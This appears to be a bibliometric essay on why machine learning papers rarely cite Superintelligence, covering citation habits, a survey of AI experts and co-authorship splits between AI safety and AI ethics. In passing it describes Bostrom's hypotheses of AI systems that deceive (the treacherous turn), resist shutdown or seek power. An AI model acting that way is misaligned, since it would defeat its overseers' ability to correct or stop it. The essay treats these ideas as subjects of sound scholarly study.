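If few technical machine learning papers cite *Superintelligence*, it is natural to conclude that its arguments had little effect on machine learning. But the count also depends on how often researchers who know an argument would cite the book for it. Suppose a share $u$ of a field's papers draw on an argument from the book, and a share $c$ of those papers cite it. If we ignore passing mentions,

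$$\text{citing rate} = u \times c.$$

A rate of 3 per 1,000 could mean that 3% of papers draw on the argument and one in ten of those cites the book, but it could equally mean that 30% draw on it and one in a hundred of those cites the book. Philosophers usually name the source of an argument they discuss, so $c$, the share of papers drawing on the argument that cite the book, is probably higher in philosophy. Part of the gap between philosophy and machine learning may come from this difference alone.

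The count may be low because machine learning researchers rarely cite anything from outside computer science. They may also take the argument from a technical paper, read one of the books without having a reason to cite it, or leave out the citation because they expect reviewers to dislike it.

### Citing habits

Citation habits are best documented in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text and speech. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) analysed 76,745 papers from the field's main archive, published between 1965 and 2022, and the 3.1 million citations in them. A program assigned each cited work to one or more of 23 fields based on its title and abstract, with an accuracy of 86%.

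| Field of the cited work | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| Computer science | 81.8% |
| Linguistics | 7.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.8% |
| Psychology | 2.6% |
| Sociology | 1.0% |
| The other 18 fields, including philosophy | About 4% |

Computer science's share of the citations rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Even psychology, which includes much research on language, gets a share about five percentage points lower than its share of citations from the average field.

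Wahle and colleagues also measure how varied the citations are, using an index that is 0 when they all go to one field and approaches 1 when they spread evenly over many. If $p_f$ is the share that goes to field $f$, the index is

$$1-\sum_f p_f^2.$$

The shares in the table give about 0.32, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.57 that the paper reports for the whole period, so the shares are easier to rely on.

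The field labels can also be wrong. A program that assigns fields based on titles and abstracts might well put *Human Compatible*, whose subtitle begins with "Artificial Intelligence", under computer science.

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found a similar change across AI as a whole. Frank and colleagues used the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications, to follow AI research from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers often cited work in philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. In a short summary of the work, they also mention that AI research has come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science.

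Social scientists, in turn, have not cited AI research in proportion to its growth. Frank adds in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* that they are less likely to cite AI papers from industry. They had certainly heard of AI by 2019, so a field can know about a development and still seldom cite the technical papers on it.

Even neighbouring fields within AI mostly cite their own papers. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares 573,126 citations with the pattern expected if authors cited papers without regard to field. Papers on language, machine learning and computer vision cited their own communities 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected. Citations between any two of these communities were rarer than expected.

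These citing habits make a low count for a philosopher's book unsurprising, but they don't show that its arguments reached machine learning researchers. Wahle and colleagues treat citations as a rough indicator of influence and conclude from their figures that language researchers don't engage enough with other fields. On that reading, these researchers rarely cite psychology because it rarely influences them, and the same could be true of Bostrom. A missing citation is less informative given these habits, but it still isn't evidence that researchers silently agree.

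Machine learning researchers also prefer recent work. In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) sampled papers from each of 20 fields in OpenAlex and calculated how old the cited works were when the papers came out. The average age was 9.4 years in language processing, 9.6 in machine learning, 11.7 in philosophy and 14.9 in history. Citations to works more than ten years old have fallen by a relative 12.8% in language processing since 2015. In machine learning, they have fallen 5.5% from their peak.

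Nguyen and Eger, in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024), found a larger change among preprints. The average age of references in language processing fell from 10.9 years in 2013 to 6.2 in 2022, while in one branch of mathematics it rose from 14.9 to 17.2. Nguyen and Eger connect the change with the field's rapid growth, which gives authors many more new papers to cite. Wahle and colleagues disagree about the cause, reporting that adjusting for growth reduces the fall in citation age only from 12.8% to 10.4%.

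Whatever its cause, the tendency to cite recent work could help explain why machine learning papers now seldom cite *Superintelligence*. The book is twelve years old, about twice the average age of a reference in those 2022 preprints. But recency can't explain why a paper in 2016 would have left it out, and it is a weaker explanation for the books by Ord and Christian, which are six years old.

Industry funding makes a small difference to what papers cite. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and found that industry-funded papers cite newer work and cite one another more. Only about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged industry funding, though, and the preference for other industry-funded papers was only about 2%.

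A change in who writes the papers may matter more. According to *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025), teams that included a social scientist or a humanities scholar accounted for 28.5% of AI research questions about societal issues in 2014 and 5.8% in 2024. Computer scientists who write about these issues now have fewer co-authors who might suggest a philosophy book.

Cathy O'Neil's popular book *Weapons of Math Destruction* would make a useful comparison, because fairness has become a standard topic in machine learning research since it came out in 2016. If technical papers on fairness seldom cite O'Neil, we could infer very little from a low count for Bostrom. If they often do, a habit of not citing popular books would be a poor explanation for that low count. Nobody seems to have published the breakdown by field that this comparison would require.

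### Arguments that arrive through another paper

A researcher may meet an argument in a technical paper and cite that paper instead of the book. Wahle and colleagues suggest, but don't test, a similar possibility in natural language processing, where researchers may see no need to cite outside work because the papers they now cite already do.

One such chain leads from *Superintelligence* to a 2026 study by Smart and colleagues. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom's warning about capable machines with badly stated goals as part of the motivation for their paper. That paper then became one of the four seeds for the 2026 study. Smart and colleagues don't cite *Superintelligence*, so anyone who counts direct citations will find no connection between the book and their study.

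These papers leave out much of Bostrom's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues keep the problem of stating a goal, but their method does not depend on the orthogonality thesis or the claim that machines will resist being switched off. Smart and colleagues ask whose values a system should follow, which is mainly a question about people. Someone who read only the 2017 paper would learn that goals are hard to specify, but not why Bostrom thinks a mistake could be fatal.

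Smart and colleagues, at the end of the chain, cite *Human Compatible*, so their ideas may have come from that book instead. They could have written the same paper if Bostrom had never published his book.

A paper's vocabulary sometimes shows a connection that is missing from its references. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts whether they knew the term "instrumental convergence". The paper cites none of the four books and credits the idea to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*. But Omohundro wrote about "drives", and the name "instrumental convergence" comes from Bostrom. Field chose the safety terms from two literature reviews, by Everitt and colleagues (2018) and Ji and colleagues (2023). A review of AI safety would almost certainly include Bostrom, so the term probably reached the survey from him through these reviews. However,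 Bostrom had already used it in his 2012 article, so its presence in the survey doesn't show that it came from his book.

Vocabulary can also suggest a connection that doesn't exist. One of the survey's respondents wrote that intelligence and autonomy are "orthogonal", which sounds like Bostrom. But technical people use the word for any two things that vary independently, and this respondent was arguing that language models have no goals of their own.

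### Absorbed ideas and older sources

Sometimes an idea becomes so familiar and widely accepted that people stop citing a source for it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this obliteration by incorporation. Physicists, for example, write $E=mc^2$ without citing Einstein's 1905 paper.

If this had happened to Bostrom's ideas, papers that use them would have become more common while the proportion citing him fell. Suppose that 100 papers discussed machines that resist shutdown in 2016 and 40 of them cited *Superintelligence*, while 2,000 papers did so in 2026 and 100 of them cited it. In this invented example, the book's yearly citations from such papers rise from 40 to 100 even as the proportion citing it falls from 40% to 5%. If the idea had failed to spread, there would be few papers about it in either year. Nobody seems to have counted how many papers use the idea and how many of those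 cite the book.

Other ideas appear without a citation to the books because they didn't come from the books. Omohundro published his argument about self-preservation in 2008, six years before *Superintelligence*. Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of control systems, described something close to the control problem in 1960. *The History of AI Rights Research* recounts that he compared machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both intelligent and obedient. He thought the two were not fully compatible, because a more intelligent slave will insist more on doing things his own way. A computer scientist who worries that capable machines will be hard to control could have got the idea from Wiener or thought of it independently.

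Scholars also reinvent one another's ideas. According to the same history, researchers on AI rights often seemed unaware of others working on similar questions. A 2007 article on robot servants called its topic "strangely neglected", but its author had missed most of the earlier writing on legal rights for machines, as well as work on transhumanism and the ethics of information. If researchers can miss each other's work within one small literature, those in machine learning can easily miss work by philosophers.

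Some claims are easier to discover independently than others. It is easy to see that a machine can't finish a task if someone switches it off. The treacherous turn is more specific because it involves deliberate deception. A paper that describes this whole scenario without a citation is therefore more likely to have been influenced by Bostrom than one that says only that machines might resist shutdown.

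### Reading without citing

Some people may have read Bostrom without citing him. Altmetric, a company that tracks online attention to research, has a page on his 2012 article, *The Superintelligent Will*. A copy of that page archived in 2024 lists 239 readers on Mendeley, a program for saving papers and managing references.

| Readers' discipline | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 45 | 19% |
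| Philosophy | 38 | 16% |
| Business and management | 18 | 8% |
| Social sciences | 16 | 7% |
| Engineering | 14 | 6% |
| Other | 64 | 27% |
| Unknown | 44 | 18% |

Only seven more computer scientists than philosophers saved the article, a difference that could easily be chance. Computer science is a much larger field, so an individual philosopher was probably more likely to save the article than an individual computer scientist. Still, some computer scientists evidently came across the argument in Bostrom's own words.

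It is harder to say whether these people read Bostrom without citing him. At least 120 of the 239 were students, and only 26 gave their status as "researcher". Many of the students will never publish a paper in which they could cite him. "Computer science" also covers much more than machine learning, and people save many papers that they never read.

The page is even weaker evidence about *Superintelligence*. The article came out in *Minds and Machines*, which publishes work on both philosophy and AI, and readers had an ordinary reason to save it with their other papers. The book sold widely to the general public, and someone who reads it at home has little reason to add it to Mendeley.

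A better measure would be the number of readers per citing paper, calculated separately for computer science and philosophy. A much higher number in computer science would be some evidence that people in that field read the article without citing it. But the comparison requires a reliable count of the article's citations by field, which doesn't seem to exist either.

### Leaving a book out to please reviewers

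A researcher who took a worry from *Superintelligence* might cite a technical paper for it instead, in case a reviewer thinks the book is speculation. Researchers rarely admit to this, so the evidence is indirect.

Wahle and colleagues say that approval from peers and the review process can make some influences hard to ignore. They also report an earlier survey of language-processing researchers, in which most respondents wanted the field to use more insights from other disciplines but thought their colleagues didn't care about this. Researchers who believe that have a reason to keep philosophy out of their papers even if it interests them. In later work on the age of references, Wahle and colleagues suggest that reviewers and conferences may favour recent papers, which would also count against a book from 2014.

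Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers in 2022 and found, as Field reports, that they preferred technical material written by machine learning researchers for their own field to more philosophical writing. An author who knows this would probably cite the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead of Russell's book. But an author who shares that preference might do the same, so the reference list doesn't show whether the author left out the book to suit readers or had never read it.

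*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* shows that researchers can also have tactical reasons to cite a book. Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom's book but kept their distance from it, which was the safest course if they were thinking of sceptical reviewers.

Public peer review allows a better test. The machine learning conference ICLR publishes its reviews online, along with revised versions of many papers. A researcher could look for cases where authors removed a reference to one of the books after a reviewer objected to it. This would miss authors who left the book out from the start, and they may be the larger group.

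### What AI experts know

All these explanations concern $c$, the share of papers using a book's argument that also cite the book. Field's survey is more useful for $u$, because Field asked people what they knew, whether or not they had cited it.

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship programme, which also funded the survey. Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% were others. These percentages fit a total of 86 people (57, 14, 8 and 7) but can't come from 111, so about 25 respondents probably didn't answer that question.

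Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The options were "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". The table leaves out "machine learning algorithms", which everyone knew.

| Term | Never heard of it or only heard of it, all | Same, academics | Know it well or a fair amount, all |
|---|---|---|---|
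| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 63% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 80% | 8% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% | Not reported |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% | Not reported |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% | 26% | Not reported |

Scalable oversight means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people. Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed.

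Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16% or so knew a little, and some of the remaining 63% had at least heard the name. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.

People can also use an idea without knowing its name. Much of machine learning uses empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Of these experts, 43% said they had never heard of it or had only heard the name, though many of them have probably used it for years.

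Something similar may be true of instrumental convergence. About 51% agreed that "self-preservation and control drives" will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, but only 37% knew even a little about the term. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% agreed with the prediction without knowing the term. They could have got the idea from a colleague, a film, or their own thinking.

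Someone could also agree with the prediction without knowing the argument, or for reasons that Bostrom would reject. The statement in the survey is that these drives will emerge "spontaneously", which could describe a machine that comes to value its own survival as people do. Bostrom claims that a machine that didn't value its survival in that way would still protect itself as a means to some other goal.

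The sample may overstate familiarity. Only about one person in ten replied, and people who already care about AI safety had more reason to reply. The safety researchers also raise the average, so the figures for academics are a better guide to ordinary machine learning researchers. But Field published the results in February 2025, and more researchers may have learned these terms since.

None of the questions mentioned the books, and a person who read *Superintelligence* ten years earlier could have forgotten the term "instrumental convergence", the name of one of its main claims. But if most machine learning academics had absorbed the book's argument, we wouldn't expect 70% of them to have at most heard of the term.

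Field suggests that people may doubt the danger more because they don't know the literature than because they reject its premises. The more familiar respondents were with instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was only −0.23, however, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion ($0.23^2 \approx 0.05$). The causation may also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have a reason to study the subject, and some study it professionally.

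In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, including an excerpt in which Russell explains the worry about alignment and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing, but no text clearly changed their beliefs. Only 87 people remained after the reading, about 22 per group, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It provides no evidence that reading a few pages would lead machine learning researchers to share Bostrom's or Russell's worries.

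### Which explanation fits best?

At least for instrumental convergence, Field's results count most heavily against obliteration by incorporation, in which researchers stop citing an idea because everybody knows it. Most of the academics surveyed barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". The explanation is more plausible for the alignment problem, since about two thirds of respondents knew at least a little about it. But the books can't be the only reason they did, because researchers were writing about "value alignment" before Christian published *The Alignment Problem*.

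The difference between the two terms fits the chain through Christiano and colleagues. Machine learning researchers began working on the problem of giving machines the right goals once it came with a method they could use. Bostrom's reasons for expecting a capable machine with the wrong goals to seek power seem to have reached fewer researchers. Some of them, such as Turner and colleagues, cited the books and worked on the argument in detail.

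Low uptake of the arguments probably doesn't fully explain a low count, though. Suppose 21% of machine learning papers came from people who knew instrumental convergence fairly well and, purely for illustration, 3 in every 1,000 papers cited *Superintelligence*. Even if all the citations came from those people, only about one in 70 of their papers would cite the book ($0.003/0.21 \approx 1.4\%$). Most of their other papers would give them no reason to mention it. That, together with a general habit of citing recent computer science, could explain most of the gap between knowing the argument and citing the book.

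Indirect routes probably account for some of the rest, since at least one can be traced. Some people surely read the books without citing them, but the Mendeley figures can't show how often. The case for strategic omission is the weakest, because every example could also be an author citing what they know.

A survey could separate these explanations by asking NeurIPS authors which of the four books they had read, where they first came across each argument, and whether they had ever decided against citing one of the books. If the researchers then checked the same authors' reference lists, they could estimate $u$ and $c$ from one group of people.

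## Do the fields that cite the books form separate communities?

Among those who cite these books, the division between AI safety and AI ethics may matter more than the one between philosophy and machine learning. Both fields include people who work on safety, which centres on control, robustness and catastrophic risk, and people who work on ethics, which centres on fairness, accountability and present harm. A philosopher who writes about machines that resist shutdown may have more in common with an engineer who trains agents to accept shutdown than with a philosopher who studies biased hiring software. If so, sorting citations by discipline would hide the more important division.

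### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller looked for this division in co-authorship. Their sample of 6,442 conference papers on safety or ethics has 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that are safety keywords, so purely safety papers score 1, purely ethics papers score 0, and mixed papers fall in between. Each author's score combines the scores of their papers.

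The two kinds of paper often appear at the same conferences. Only 1,461 of the 6,442 papers come from the three conferences that specialise in ethics, fairness or security, so at least 1,498 of the 2,959 purely ethics papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning or language.

Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and measured homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. Suppose A, B and C work on safety, and X, Y and Z work on ethics. A, B and C have each written with one another, Y has written with X and Z, and C has written with X. Five of these six links are within a group, so homophily is 83%.

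| | All links | Links involving safety | Links involving ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented network of six authors | 83% | 75% | 67% |
| Roytburg and Miller, authors | 83.1% | 73.5% | 68.2% |
| Roytburg and Miller, papers | 71.2% | 46.5% | 61.6% |

*Share of links that stay within one group*

The overall figure is higher than either group's because the link between C and X counts against both groups but only once in the total.

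Some homophily would arise by chance. To find out how much, we can keep the links in the small network and assign the three safety labels and three ethics labels at random. There are 20 ways to do this, and their average homophily is 40%. Two of the 20 give 83% or more, so in a network this small the result could easily be luck. Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels of 4,564 authors 1,000 times. In a second test, they rewired the links but kept each author's number of links the same. Both tests almost never produced homophily as high as the 83.1% they observed. We can calculate from their percentages that random mixing would give about 51%, which is the baseline for judging the 83.1%.

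In the paper network, two papers are linked if they share an author. Homophily is lower there, and more than half of the links involving a safety paper connect it to an ethics paper. Roytburg and Miller explain that someone who writes one paper with safety colleagues and another with ethics colleagues connects the two literatures, even if those colleagues never work together.

### Authors on both sides

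Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 27% wrote only about safety, 22% only about ethics and 51% about both. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea of two closed groups, or with Roytburg and Miller's statement that over four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused" on one side.

By Roytburg and Miller's definitions, a purely safety author can't have written with a purely ethics author, because their joint paper would have to score both 1 and 0. Any co-authorship between the groups must therefore involve someone with a mixed record. But the percentages in the table are exactly consistent only if there are two groups, with no third for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned each mixed author to the side that matched most of that author's keywords. The 83.1% would then mean that people mostly write with others who lean the same way,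 which is a weaker claim.

The shuffling test is also too easy to pass, because authors get their labels from their papers and co-authors share papers. Suppose we labelled each paper by tossing a coin and gave each author the majority label of their three papers. Two authors with one paper in common would get the same label 62.5% of the time, and two with two papers in common 75% of the time, even though no author prefers either subject. Shuffling the authors' labels removes this effect from the shuffled data but not from the real data. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then work out the authors' labels again.

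The share of mixed authors is a rough check that avoids this problem. If people with two papers had drawn them at random from the collection, about 59% would be mixed ($1 - 0.446^2 - 0.459^2$), and people with more papers would be mixed more often. The actual share is lower, at 51%, so authors seem to prefer one side, although half have also published on the other.

Some of those papers may count as mixed only because of the keywords. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which could easily appear in a paper on fairness. In a trial on papers sorted by hand, the safety keywords matched 41% of papers that weren't about safety, and the ethics keywords matched 56% of papers that weren't about ethics. A language model later removed many irrelevant papers, but it didn't correct the scores of those that remained.

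Roytburg and Miller also report that contact between the fields depends on very few people. According to their abstract, including the version in the July 2026 conference proceedings, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections, but the figures in their table are for authors. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics authors. The figure is still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with the two fields and would appear in any network where a few people write a great many papers.

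The distances between authors suggest that safety and ethics don't form two camps, because AI ethics looks more like scattered small groups than a single community. Five links or fewer connect 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. The cross-field figure would be 21.5% if the field labels were shuffled, so the fields are somewhat separate. But two ethics authors are less likely to be this closely connected than an ethics author and a safety author.

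### Collaboration and citation

None of this shows who cites whom. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship because it is direct evidence that people work together, whereas citations are noisy, one-directional and an imperfect sign of how readers received an idea. They acknowledge that co-authorship measures social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between the groups.

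*What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis by doctoral students in social science, uses co-authorship for similar reasons. The students chose 200 papers that people in AI safety regard as central and found that over 95% of the 1,815 authors belong to one connected network. This is weak evidence of a close community, because with about nine authors per paper, a few shared names can connect almost everyone. The main clusters were academic and commercial, linked largely by researchers who had moved between universities and companies. Anyone looking only for a division between safety and ethics would miss this one. The students compare the field to a trading zone, where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power but keep their independence.

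Researchers can cite the same book without working together. An ethicist and a safety engineer could both cite *Superintelligence* without having met or heard of each other's work.

### Common problems, few references

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines intellectual contact more directly. It compares about 3,550 papers, half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT. The safety papers come from an earlier review and from 35 laboratories, research centres and other sources. A language model rated each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engages with the other field and how far it combines the concerns of both.

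Of the papers, 95.4% were rated as disengaged. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and most of the rest do so only briefly. Of the 163 papers that do more, 72 set the two agendas side by side, 59 try to connect them, and 32 mainly attack the other field. People checked 272 of the ratings, and agreement was decent but far from perfect (Cohen's kappa was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

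Papers in both fields still deal with many of the same problems, such as opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed risks and remedies for each field and matched every paper against both lists. Even among disengaged papers, 17% of ethics papers' matches and 28% of safety papers' matches came from the other field's list. The wording of abstracts has also become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the language of ethics. This is weak evidence of contact, since AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound similar.

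Safety and ethics papers that engage with the other field tend to be about values and governance rather than engineering. They mention discrimination as a risk more often than papers that don't engage (42–50% against 35%), but are less often about methods for fairness (18–25% against 30%). None of these differences is statistically significant on its own once Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh correct for the number of comparisons. If the pattern is real, though, the line between the humanities and machine learning still matters, because safety and ethics would be connected mostly through the kind of work that philosophers and lawyers do, while engineers in the two fields would ignore each other.

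Catastrophic risk, the subject that connects the four books, is one of the topics the fields share. About 44% of the papers that try to connect the fields discuss how to anticipate catastrophe and whether it is usually presented correctly. The share is also about 44% among papers that attack the other field, but only 21% among those that set the two agendas side by side without doing either. Some of the ethicists who discuss catastrophe may therefore cite Bostrom or Ord to disagree with them.

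Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assumed the division between the fields. They counted every paper at AIES as ethics, even one about controlling superintelligent machines. Their results can show how the two collections differ, but not whether researchers would fall into these two groups if nobody had sorted them in advance.

### How wide is AI safety?

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), the same authors had already argued that one of the groups, AI safety, is much broader than existential risk. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The most common topic was noise and outliers, for example a classifier that has to learn from wrongly labelled pictures, and only a few papers directly discussed existential risk. The authors want people to see AI safety as a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, like that in aviation. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh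 adds that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines engineers who are already fixing unreliable systems, though she would keep unlikely catastrophes on the agenda.

The search partly explains why the field looks so broad. It covered papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a routine word in statistics. Papers that gave no safety reason for the work were excluded, which partly addresses this problem. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints, so it missed much of the recent work on language models that deceive their users or resist control.

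*AI Safety for Everyone* cites both *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice* in a footnote on the movements that link AI safety with existential risk, such as effective altruism and longtermism. The footnote also describes criticism of those movements. A citation index would connect the paper to both books, although it argues that their subject shouldn't define the field of AI safety.

Definitions of safety vary just as much in other papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers 69,290 papers, puts misalignment, misuse and loss of control in one category, and reliability and explainability in another. Roytburg and Miller could count the paper on a classifier that fails in snow as safety, but *Whose Safety?* would not. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the meaning of safety has been expanding and now includes matters such as mental wellbeing.

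| Study | What counts as safety | What the authors measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | Papers with any of 114 keywords, from robustness to existential risk | Who writes with whom | 83.1% of links stay within a group |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | An earlier review, plus papers from 35 laboratories and other sources | Engagement with the other field | 95.4% of papers are disengaged |
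| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Papers on safe, robust or aligned AI | Subjects | Few papers directly discuss existential risk |

These results can all be true, even though they seem to conflict. Two researchers can study the same fault in a model and describe it in similar words without ever writing together or mentioning each other's field. The split looks deeper when measured by collaboration or explicit debate than when measured by the problems researchers study. A broad definition of safety also includes many engineers who have no stake in the debate over extinction.

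### Where the books' readers probably stand

Machine learning researchers who study loss of control may well be closer to the philosophers who cite Bostrom than to the ethics researchers at their own conferences. This is an inference that none of these studies tests. Roytburg and Miller left out journals, where philosophers mostly publish, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say their ethics collection doesn't cover philosophy published elsewhere.

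Some indirect evidence suggests that AI safety and AI ethics are separate communities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected safety papers from OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Ord worked, and Russell's centre at Berkeley. They chose these sources partly from earlier surveys, so people who map the field evidently see these philosophers and engineers as part of one community. They also found that subjects such as self-improving machines appear almost only in the safety papers. However, about 4% of the AI ethics literature may cite Bostrom, so his readers aren't all in the safety community. The evidence also doesn't cover engineers who work on mislabelled pictures, who may have little connection with either group.

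Bibliographic coupling, which counts the references that papers share, could test the inference that machine learning papers on loss of control are closer to philosophy papers on AI risk than to ethics papers from the same machine learning conferences. The count would have to leave out the four books, which would otherwise create part of the closeness being tested. Comparing whole reference lists would also be misleading, because machine learning papers of every kind cite the same technical work, and the two machine learning groups would look close whatever their authors thought about catastrophe. References in the introductions, where authors explain why a problem matters, would be more informative. If the loss-of-control papers shared more of those with the ethics papers than with the philosophy papers, the inference would be wrong.

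A simpler check would be to count how many papers in each half of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's existing collection cite each of the four books, leaving out papers from the institutes where Bostrom, Ord and Russell worked. If ethics papers cited *Superintelligence* about as often as safety papers did, the division between the two fields would not explain which papers cite the book, though it might still explain which ones cite it in agreement.
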